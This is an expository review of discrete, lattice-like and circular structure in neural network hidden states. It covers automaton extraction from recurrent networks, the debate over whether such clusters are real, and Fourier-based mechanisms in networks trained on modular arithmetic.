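# Discrete and lattice-like structure in the continuous representations of neural networks

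## What discrete structure in a continuous vector means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input into a list of numbers, or vector, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The intermediate numbers can take any value, within the limits of the computer's rounding. Yet researchers often find that, in trained networks, these vectors occupy a few small regions, are evenly spaced or lie on a circle. These arrangements resemble, respectively, the states, integers and remainders in an ordinary computer program. If the resemblance is close enough, a program that people can read and check might replace all or part of the network.

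### Hidden states and training

A hidden state is the vector of a network's internal activations at one layer or one time step. The network's representation is its mapping from inputs to hidden states, including the distances and directions between those states.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) writes the hidden state at step i as h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i), where x_i is the new symbol, and the output as y_i = g(h_i). The functions f and g are the same at every step, so anything the network retains about earlier symbols must be stored in the vector h. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives an example with a hidden state of two numbers, starting at (0, 0). The letter a adds 1 to the first number and the letter b adds 1 to the second. A threshold then turns any positive number into 1. The string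 aaa leads to (1, 0) and aab to (1, 1), so the hidden state records which letters have occurred. Each number can only be 0 or 1, so the hidden state has four possible values. Most trained networks use functions without such a jump, so their hidden states could in principle land anywhere.

A transformer, the design behind large language models, keeps one vector for each input symbol. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), each vector has 768 numbers. In each layer, an attention step adds to each vector a weighted mix of information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Because there is one vector per symbol, a transformer's memory grows with the length of the input. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) formally contrasts this with recurrent networks. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network has a single hidden-state vector, which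 can return to an earlier value. This makes the network easy to compare with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each input symbol.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs and has no term for tidy hidden states. Weight decay also shrinks every weight a little at each step. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) usually shrinks weights by one part in a thousand per step, so a weight that gets no opposing gradient from the training examples falls to about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. On one of the paper's tasks, composing permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved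 the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training.

Grokking is a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. In Power and colleagues' best-known run, on division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen examples took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The term describes accuracy curves, not hidden states. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as distinct events.

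### The forms of structure

Tight clusters are the simplest form of discrete structure. Suppose four inputs produce the hidden states (0.98, 0.03), (1.01, −0.02), (0.02, 0.97) and (−0.01, 1.02). The first two points are about 0.06 apart, as are the last two, while points from different pairs are more than 1.3 apart. Two labels could replace the four vectors, A for the first pair and B for the second.

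Clusters can also form a regular shape. When a network stores two bits, the four clusters are sometimes the corners of a parallelogram. For example, if the bit pair 00 is at (1, 1), the first bit adds (2, 0.5) and the second adds (0.5, 1.5), then 10 is at (3, 1.5), 01 at (1.5, 2.5) and 11 at (3.5, 3). Switching a bit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector to the hidden state whatever the other bit is, so a later layer can read either bit with one weighted sum. Michaud and colleagues also found bits stored in clusters with no regular shape.

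A point lattice extends the idea from bits to integers. Its points have the form h = Ak + b, where k is a vector of integers, the columns of the matrix A are the steps and b is the origin. Michaud and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with points at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these points are multiples of 1.5, so the points are 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. There is no point for k = 3. Missing points are common in practice because not every combination of integers comes up in the data. With the steps of the parallelogram above, k = (3, −1) gives the point (6.5, 1). Some recurrent networks trained on integer tasks arrange their hidden states this way.

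Points evenly spaced on a circle suit modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, as on a clock face. With twelve remainders, the number k sits at an angle of 30k degrees, and adding a number rotates the point by that number's angle. For example, 9 + 5 gives 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, the position of 2. Networks trained on modular addition can learn such circles, though not always with the numbers in counting order.

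A Fourier component is the part of a pattern that repeats at one frequency. It has a strength and a phase (how far along its cycle it starts). Any list of twelve values, one per remainder, is a sum of waves that complete zero to six full cycles around the clock. The one-cycle wave places the numbers around a circle in counting order, while the five-cycle wave places consecutive numbers 150 degrees apart, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on.

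Near-binary weights are a property of the network's connections. A row of weights such as 0.01, 0.99, 1.00 and −0.02 rounds to 0, 1, 1 and 0 with little change. Whether weights are near-binary depends on the coordinates used for the hidden states. If the update f is linear apart from a constant, multiplying all hidden states by an invertible matrix and compensating in the weights gives a network with identical outputs but quite different weights. Michaud and colleagues use this freedom to look for coordinates in which the weights become simple, then round any weight within 0.01 of an integer. A point lattice remains a point lattice under such a change of coordinates, but a circle generally becomes an ellipse, and the weights usually stop being near-binary.

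A module is a group of units that does one job and is only weakly connected to the rest of the network. For example, four units could have weights near 1 within the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and weights near 0.01 between the pairs. If one pair tracks whether the number of ones in the input so far is even, and the other tracks the number of zeros modulo 3, the network has six combined states, which a two-state machine and a three-state machine running in parallel can describe. The term "module" is unrelated to modular arithmetic.

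"Lattice" also has a mathematical meaning unrelated to spacing. An order lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Among the divisors of 12, ordered by divisibility, 4 and 6 have the least upper bound 12 and the greatest lower bound 2. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses the word in this sense. It treats a concept such as "bird" as a set of objects together with the attributes they share, and each attribute corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space with a cut-off along it. Any table of objects and attributes yields an order lattice, so the informative question is whether the lattice matches a known hierarchy of concepts. From here on, "lattice" alone means a point lattice.

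### Why finitely many states prove little

There are 2,047 strings of zeros and ones up to length 10, counting the empty one. Any deterministic network that reads them, even an untrained one, ends in at most 2,047 different hidden states, so a table can list everything it does on those strings. Computer rounding also makes the number of possible states finite. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) observes that a recurrent network with D hidden numbers, each held in k bits, is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. For 100 units at 32 bits, that is roughly 10^963 states. Describing the network this way is correct, but it doesn't help us understand what the network learned.

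Clusters can also form without training. Take a hidden state of one number with the rule h′ = 0.25h + 0.75x, where x is the incoming bit. From any starting point between 0 and 1, a zero sends h somewhere between 0 and 0.25, and a one sends it somewhere between 0.75 and 1. The result is two groups sorted by the latest bit, with smaller groups inside them sorted by the bit before. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, showed the same effect in networks with random weights, whose update rules also shrink the space of hidden states. According to Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, these clusters correspond to recent input histories that are useful for prediction.

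So a finding needs something more, and one candidate is that histories that are interchangeable for the task share a state. Consider the streaming parity task, in which the network reports after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd. The strings 01 and 10 are interchangeable for this task because both have an odd number of ones, while 11 has an even number. The squeezing rule above puts 01 near 11 and far from 10, so if a trained network puts 01 and 10 together, that kind of squeezing does not explain it. State merging is the process by which hidden states for different histories become the same point. The term can also mean an analyst's step of treating several hidden states as one. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses it in this second sense.

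Regular spacing is another candidate. A hundred freely placed points in the plane take 200 numbers to specify, whereas a two-dimensional lattice takes six numbers for A and b, plus the integer labels. The steps have to be coarse, because the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 also fit a lattice with step 0.1, as does every list of numbers with one decimal place. A convincing lattice has steps much wider than the scatter around its points, and not too many empty places. Even spacing may also simply come from the data. If the inputs are integers and the update is linear, an input of 3 moves the hidden state three times as far as an input of 1. Power and colleagues gave their network each number as an arbitrary symbol with no internal structure, so a circle in that network cannot be a copy of the input format.

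Structure that persists on longer or unseen inputs is much stronger evidence than a count of states. The table of 2,047 strings has no entry for a string of length 11. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network on parity strings up to length 10 and found that its error also went to zero on much longer strings, in tests up to length 10,000. During training, the network first had a separate state for each history, branching like a tree, and then the states merged until finitely many remained. When a task has only finitely many inputs, researchers can test all of them instead of testing longer strings. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, uses tasks with about a hundred possible inputs and evaluates all of them at every checkpoint, so accuracy on the held-out inputs is not estimated from a sample.

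### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that hidden states look discrete is different from the claim that the network uses the discreteness, and both are different from the claim that a symbolic description reproduces the network exactly.

Whether states look discrete depends partly on how they are observed. Van Rossem and Saxe count two hidden states as one when the distance between them is below a small threshold, and a different threshold could give a different count. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) compared clusters of hidden states with the known states of the automata behind the training data, and found that the match depended heavily on the clustering method and its settings. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* gives a more extreme example, in which a point moves around a circle at constant speed. If an observer records only which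 side of a line the point is on, a collection of such points at different speeds generates a language from the context-free class, which is beyond what finite automata can recognise. With three regions instead of two, the same motion generates a language from a still more complex class.

Whether a network uses its clusters as discrete states depends on how it behaves on later inputs. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and closeness does not guarantee that. Kolen started a three-unit network from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. Within 17 steps some of them were giving different outputs from others, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region the network visits. A clustering program would have treated the original ball as one state. A direct test is to replace each hidden state with the centre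 of its cluster and let the network keep running. If the outputs stay the same, the variation within clusters did not affect them. One can also move a hidden state into another cluster and check that the output changes to match. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* offers a speculative reason to expect some networks to pass such tests, which is that a unit that is cleanly on or off gives a reliable signal even when its input is noisy.

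Extraction means producing an automaton, formula or program from a trained network's weights or hidden states. One method is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces given input-output pairs. An extracted description is faithful if it reproduces what the network does, including its mistakes. If a parity network gets some string of length 40 wrong, the two-state automaton that computes parity correctly is not a fully faithful description of that network. Such a mismatch can go unnoticed in testing. Michaud and colleagues count a task as solved when the extracted program has 100% accuracy on it, and they kept only tasks on which the network had also reached 100%. The program and network therefore agree on the test data, but they may not agree on other inputs.

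An exact description does not require visible structure either. The automaton with 10^963 states is exact for its network even if the hidden states are spread evenly through space. A description can also match every output without matching the hidden states one for one. The automaton that van Rossem and Saxe extracted from their parity network had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm reduced it to the two-state machine, with identical outputs, by merging states that were distinct in the network.

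## Clusters and automata observed in recurrent networks

The oldest evidence of discrete structure comes from recurrent networks trained on formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that obey some rule, such as "no three zeros in a row", and it is regular if a finite automaton can check the rule. The network reads a string and outputs whether it belongs to the language. In 1989, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland concluded that clusters of hidden states in such networks could represent the states of the automaton that had generated the training strings. Other researchers then tried to extract a complete automaton from the clusters.

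### Reading an automaton from cells

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Giles, Miller and colleagues hypothesized that training divides the hidden space into well-separated regions that correspond to automaton states. To find these regions, they divided each hidden unit's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal parts. With N units, this gives q^N cells, each a candidate state.

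Take the streaming parity task, which needs two states, and suppose that a network with two hidden units has learned it. The output is "odd" when the first unit is above 0.5. With q = 2 there are four cells, and the procedure might produce this table (the numbers are invented):

| Cell | First hidden state to reach it | After a 0 | After a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (low, low) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1), in A | (0.9, 0.3), in B |
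| B (high, low) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.7), in C | (0.2, 0.3), in A |
| C (high, high) | (0.8, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.8), in C | (0.1, 0.3), in A |

The search begins at the network's starting state, in cell A. A zero leads back to A, so the automaton gets a loop there. A one leads to a new cell, B, which becomes a new state. The search then tries both symbols from B, which adds C, and both symbols from C, which adds nothing new, so it stops without visiting the fourth cell. A standard minimisation algorithm then compares the states. B and C both give the output "odd", and from either one, a one leads to A and a zero leads to C. They therefore give the same outputs for any further input, so the algorithm combines them, leaving the two-state parity machine.

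The procedure follows only the first hidden state to reach each cell, so the automaton would not reflect a later state in the same cell that behaved differently.

For their main test, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random language whose smallest automaton has 10 states, without looking at the automaton themselves. They trained four networks on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, and three learned the training set. They extracted the same 10-state automaton from a network with ten hidden units at q = 2 and from one with six hidden units at q = 2, 3 and 4. Other values of q gave automata that were all different and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers correctly guessed that the recurring automaton was the one for the language. It classifies strings of any length correctly, so it is not an exact description of the networks, which misclassified a small share,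 usually under 1%, of the 65,535 strings up to length 15.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how to choose q. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets, extracted automata with q from 2 to 10, and kept the automata that classified every training string correctly. With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.6% of random strings of length 1,000. The smallest of the remaining automata misclassified 0.02%, and the larger ones 4.4%. With only 100 training strings, the networks and the smallest automata both misclassified about 38% of the strings up to length 15. Extraction could therefore correct errors when a network had nearly learned the rule, but not when it had failed to learn it. The selection also favours small automata that fit the training set, so the result is simple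 partly because of how the analyst chose it.

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that an analyst who divides a continuous space into cells can produce an automaton that the underlying dynamics do not contain. One of the examples is a single number that follows the rule x′ = 4x(1 − x), with output A below 0.5 and B above it. Starting from 0.30, the next values are 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02, so the outputs, including the start, are A, B, B, B, A. Suppose the cell procedure uses two cells, one for each output. The start is in A and leads to 0.84, which is in B. Because 0.84 leads to 0.54, which is also in B, the procedure records a loop and stops. The resulting automaton outputs A once and then B forever, although the fifth output should be A.

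Smaller cells only delay the point at which an extracted state needs two different successors for the same input, because nearby points separate here as they did in Kolen's three-unit network. For example, starting points of 0.30 and 0.31 both give A and then B, but the third output is B for one and A for the other. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to distinguish a machine with a few states and random transitions from a deterministic machine with a great many states.

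Kolen's examples are constructed systems, not networks trained on a language, so they show how extraction can fail but not how often it does. Kolen also exempts from this criticism engineers who want an automaton and discard the network afterwards, since for them it hardly matters whether the network's dynamics were finite-state.

Casey (1996) gave a theoretical reply in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proving that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. This justifies looking for the states, provided that the network really performs the computation. A network that drifts into errors on long strings, as many of Omlin and Giles's did, does not clearly meet that condition, and a finite test cannot establish that a network meets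 it.

### Extraction by queries

By the late 2010s, networks had hundreds of hidden units, and splitting each unit's range into even two parts gave far too many cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string is in the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher either confirms that a proposed automaton is correct or gives a string on which it fails.

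With a parity network as the teacher, L* might first query the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts only 1, so that string must lead to a different state from the other two. Queries on 10 and 11 then determine the transitions out of that state, and L* proposes the two-state machine. Membership queries can be answered by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings.

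Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately, by dividing the hidden space into regions and comparing the resulting automaton with the one L* proposes. The whole space starts as one region. In the parity case, the strings 0 and 1 end in the same region but in different states of the proposed automaton. The algorithm finds a continuation on which those two states differ and runs the network on both extended strings. If the network's output differs from the proposed automaton's on either string, that string is returned to L* as a counterexample. If the outputs match on both, the region was too coarse, and a classifier splits it. Most splits add exactly one region, but the first is finer so that the search does not stop too soon.

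This partly answers Kolen's criticism that earlier methods ignored the definition of a state by its future outputs. The regions serve only to find counterexamples, and every state in the final automaton is there because the network treated some actual strings differently, which is close to that definition. Even when the two automata agree, neither is guaranteed to be equivalent to the network.

The experiments used GRUs and LSTMs, recurrent networks with learned gates that control what the hidden state keeps. The first test used the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two symbols that have served as a benchmark since 1982. The method recovered all seven from networks with 100 units per layer, in under 2 seconds each. The second test used nine GRUs trained on random languages defined by 10-state automata over three symbols. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states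 and one had 155. Their average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8% at every string length tested, up to 1,000. On the same networks, the cell method with q = 2 did not finish in 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

On harder languages, the method found errors in the networks themselves. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. L* later proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. The researchers suspected that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

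Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. For networks trained on this language, each automaton that L* produced was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The extraction reached depth 8 within the 400-second limit. The size of such an automaton depends on when the extraction stops, so it is not evidence that the network has that many states.

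L* builds its automaton from the network's outputs, and the hidden states are used only to search for counterexamples. A small, accurate automaton obtained this way is therefore good evidence about the network's behaviour but weak evidence that its hidden states form clusters.

### Extraction by merging

Merrill and Tsilivis's 2022 method depends much more directly on distances and directions between hidden states. It first builds a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for each distinct prefix of the sample strings. Each state stores the network's decision and hidden state after reading that prefix. The method then merges two states if their decisions match and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99). For a parity network and the strings 01, 10 and 11, the tree has six states. If the hidden states for the empty string, 0 and 11 nearly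 coincide, and those for 1, 01 and 10 do too, merging leaves two states. The merged automaton has loops, so unlike the tree it can process strings longer than any in the sample.

Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units on 100,000 strings of length 100 for each Tomita language. Using 300 short strings for extraction, their state-merging method recovered the correct automaton for the first six languages in all five runs, and for the seventh in three of five. The runs used the same trained network but different extraction strings. On the seventh language, k-means clustering gave an automaton with 57% accuracy, while merging averaged 99.6%. On one of the easiest languages, with a similarity threshold of 0.5, the method merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string, while a very strict threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant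 states.

More surprisingly, Merrill and Tsilivis found that a network's hidden states can keep merging after its accuracy has stopped improving. All their networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the training data, and training continued for about twenty more. For the first six languages, the number of states after merging tended to keep falling, with some sharp upward spikes, and the minimised automata settled at the smallest possible size. On the sixth language, they needed far fewer strings to extract a correct automaton after 20 passes than after two, although accuracy was the same at both points. Giles and colleagues had already seen a related pattern while a network was learning the fourth Tomita language. The number of extracted states rose and then fell to four, the correct number.

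### Number variables that are graded

Research since then has moved from reading network states to changing them. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) trained networks to read 1 to 20 items followed by a marker, then produce one response symbol per item and stop. No symbol stood for a number, so the networks had to develop any representation of quantity themselves. Training excluded the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, and the analysis covered networks with over 99% accuracy.

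Researchers compared the networks with short programs. One program adds one for each item, subtracts one for each response, and stops at zero. To test whether a network keeps such a count, they trained a rotation of its hidden state to gather the count into a few coordinates, then copied those coordinates from one run into another. If a run with three responses left receives the count from a run with eight left, the network should produce eight more responses and stop.

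When the items and responses were different symbols, the counting-down program fitted GRUs and LSTMs better than a program that keeps two separate counts. In one LSTM with 20 units, the count also moved along a line in roughly integer-sized steps. MIPS, a system by Michaud and colleagues, uses this sort of regularity to write Python programs. However, single units were a poor guide to how the network worked. Two units in that LSTM closely tracked the count, but copying both between runs produced the expected behaviour only 40% of the time.

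The count was not fully discrete either. Copying worked less well for larger numbers and when the old and new counts were further apart. If the count were stored as a discrete symbol, copying should fail equally often whatever its value. Grant and colleagues point out that small numbers were more common both in the networks' training and in the data used to find the rotation, so some of this variation may come from the measurement.

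A version of Kolen's problem arose again when items and responses used the same symbol. Neither program fitted the GRUs well under a rotation, but both fitted with over 95% success when any invertible linear map was allowed. Both can fit because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other. Although the more flexible map did not make every program fit, since a third reached only 89% on these networks, successful interventions still did not single out one program.

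Small transformers solved the same task without keeping a running count. When the researchers replaced the latest first-layer hidden state of a two-layer transformer with one from another sequence, the model continued as if nothing had changed in 96% of cases, because it recomputed the answer from the earlier symbols at each step. Hidden states therefore correspond much less directly to automaton states outside recurrent networks.

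### Larger alphabets and real data

The classic experiments used two or three symbols, but many practical inputs are numbers. A symbolic automaton labels each transition with a condition, such as "the input is above zero", instead of a single symbol. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) describes several extensions of query learning to infinite alphabets, including one by Drews and D'Antoni that combines L* with a method for learning the conditions. *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* (Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) extends L* to conditions on rational numbers, where there is always another possible input between any two.

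Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), apply state merging to networks that read real numbers. The "lattice" in the title is an order lattice, here of intervals ordered by inclusion. They adapted the Tomita languages by replacing the two symbols with numbers from −10 to 0 and from 0 to 10. The networks were between 96% and almost 100% accurate, but the extracted automata agreed with them on only 63% to 99% of strings, depending on the language. Most disagreements were strings that the network accepted and the automaton rejected, which Slimi and colleagues attribute to using too few sample strings. The analyst still has to divide the input range in advance, but can tell from the sample that a division is too coarse when two sequences fall in the same intervals and get different outputs.

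Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, returned to clustering and applied it to real language data. A transducer is an automaton that also produces output, for example turning "run" and a third-person tag into "runs". Ginn and colleagues clustered the hidden states of simple recurrent networks with k-means and split any cluster in which one input symbol led to conflicting transitions. On Tajik word forms, the resulting transducer was 93.8% accurate, the same as one written by experts, while two older learning algorithms scored zero. On Ingrian, the method reached 44%, against 93% for the expert-written transducer. Ginn and colleagues were extracting transducers for engineering use, which Kolen exempted, and they designed the training to make extraction easier. This makes the networks less useful as evidence of spontaneous clustering. The training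 included a penalty on how far the update can stretch differences between hidden states, which they hoped would pull the states towards fixed points.

### Competing causes of merging

Inspection can show that hidden states have merged, and tests on new strings can support an extracted automaton. The cause of the merging is harder to identify, because several explanations predict the same clusters. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that growing weights push each hidden unit towards its limits of −1 and 1. A network whose units were all exactly at those limits would be a finite automaton. They also mention a proposed phase of training in which networks compress information after fitting the data, and a possible link to grokking. Van Rossem and Saxe have since proposed a mathematical model of why states merge.

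The weights in Merrill and Tsilivis's networks did grow, as the first explanation requires, but longer training could have separately caused both the growth and the merging. A more direct test would limit the size of the weights and check whether states still merge while accuracy stays at 100%.

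## Circles and square waves observed in networks trained on modular arithmetic

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and outputs the remainder of a + b after division by p. The task doesn't require a memory that is updated symbol by symbol, which is where a recurrent network has to keep its discrete structure. There are only p² possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can train the network on some of them, test it on all the others and check every output against a formula. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and learns a vector for it, called the number's embedding.

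### The first pictures

Power and colleagues, who first described grokking on tasks like this, also plotted the output weights of networks that had generalised. For addition modulo 97, they showed each number's weights as a point in two dimensions. The 97 points lay along a loop on which neighbouring numbers differed by 8. A Fourier component with twelve cycles produces this order. Adding 8 advances the wave by 12 × 8/97 = 96/97 of a cycle, which is the same as moving back by 1/97, so numbers 8 apart end up side by side.

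The loops were clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The pictures came from t-SNE, which keeps close points close but distorts larger distances. They could not show that the points were evenly spaced, or that the network used the loop to add.

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 training steps. The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, at several frequencies in parallel. For frequency k, the number a has the angle 360ka/p degrees, and its embedding contains the cosine and sine of that angle.

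Take p = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, whose answer is 2. At k = 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round than the last, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Together they make 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The network holds only cosines and sines, so it has to add the angles indirectly, using two identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

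sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 5, the cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975, and for 4 they are −0.901 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, cos(360k(a + b − c)/p). This takes only a weighted sum of the two values just found, with the cosine and sine of c's own angle as the weights. The score is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

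| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score not far below the right answer. The other two frequencies arrange the numbers around the circle in different orders, so a candidate close to the answer on one circle is far from it on another. All the waves peak together at the right answer (constructive interference) and largely cancel elsewhere. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the nearest wrong answers would score only about 0.0015 below the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

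Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the waves found in its weights by changing parts of the network and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 feed-forward units with formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. This is strong evidence about the mechanism, although the formulas are not an exact copy of the network. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the outputs, and replacing the outputs with this sum lowers the loss.

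Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on them at earlier checkpoints. During the first 1,400 steps, it memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. Until about step 9,400, its answers on the training pairs then depended increasingly on the waves, although the test loss barely moved. The test loss fell suddenly only in the last phase, up to about step 14,000, while the network was losing the memorised solution. The mechanism had therefore formed gradually before accuracy rose abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats this as the most complete demonstration of such a measure. It also notes that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

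### Weights written down in advance

In the same month, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, approached the problem from the other direction and wrote down weights that solve it. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares the sum of its inputs. A unit with frequency k has a cosine wave of input weights over the values of a, with phase φ_a, and another over the values of b, with phase φ_b. Write A and B for the two angles, 2πka/p + φ_a and 2πkb/p + φ_b. The unit computes

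(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) depends only on the sum of a and b, so squaring replaces the multiplications in the trigonometric identities. The output weights form a third cosine wave, over the candidates c, with phase φ_out. Multiplying the two waves gives a term ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ_a + φ_b − φ_out). If φ_out = φ_a + φ_b, the phases cancel and this term peaks at the right answer in every unit. The other terms keep random phases that differ between units, so they mostly average out in a wide network.

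Gromov then trained networks by plain gradient descent and found nearly the same solution. The weights had the formula's frequencies, and φ_a + φ_b − φ_out was close to zero for most units. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula, because training can adjust the phases to cancel the unwanted terms better than random phases do. The formula also works with other activation functions, including ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but needs more units. Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' did not, so weight decay is not always necessary for grokking.

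The method covers any task of the form f(a) + g(b) modulo p, such as a² + b². Gromov had no such formula for multiplication, but an observation by Power and colleagues suggests one. Every non-zero remainder modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from 3⁰. To multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, or 5. Leaving zero aside, the same waves would work for multiplication if the numbers went around the circle in the order of these powers. Because the symbols are arbitrary, multiplying is the same task as adding exponents for a network that never sees zero.

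### The clock and the pizza

Networks that learn a circle of embeddings can use it to add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59, one with ordinary learned attention and one with constant attention that added the two embeddings. Both kinds usually learned circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used them differently. The "clock" method, their name for the method of Nanda and colleagues, adds the two angles to get a new point on the circle. The "pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two embeddings, which usually lies inside the circle.

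With p = 12 and k = 1, the pairs (9, 5), (8, 6) and (11, 3) all have the answer 2, which sits at 60 degrees. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is at 210 degrees, half a radius from the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is also at 210 degrees, but at 0.87 of the radius. The midpoint of 11 and 3 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 30 degrees and half a radius. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre. Doubling either 210 or 30 degrees gives 60 degrees, after removing any full turn, so the direction of the line gives the answer. A network can approximately double the angle using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

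The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 12, for example, the pairs 10 and 4 and 9 and 3 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 2 and 0. The score of candidate c is |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the output is weaker for some differences between a and b. The clock method's score lacks the first factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in their constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, and the clock formula only 75%. One circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

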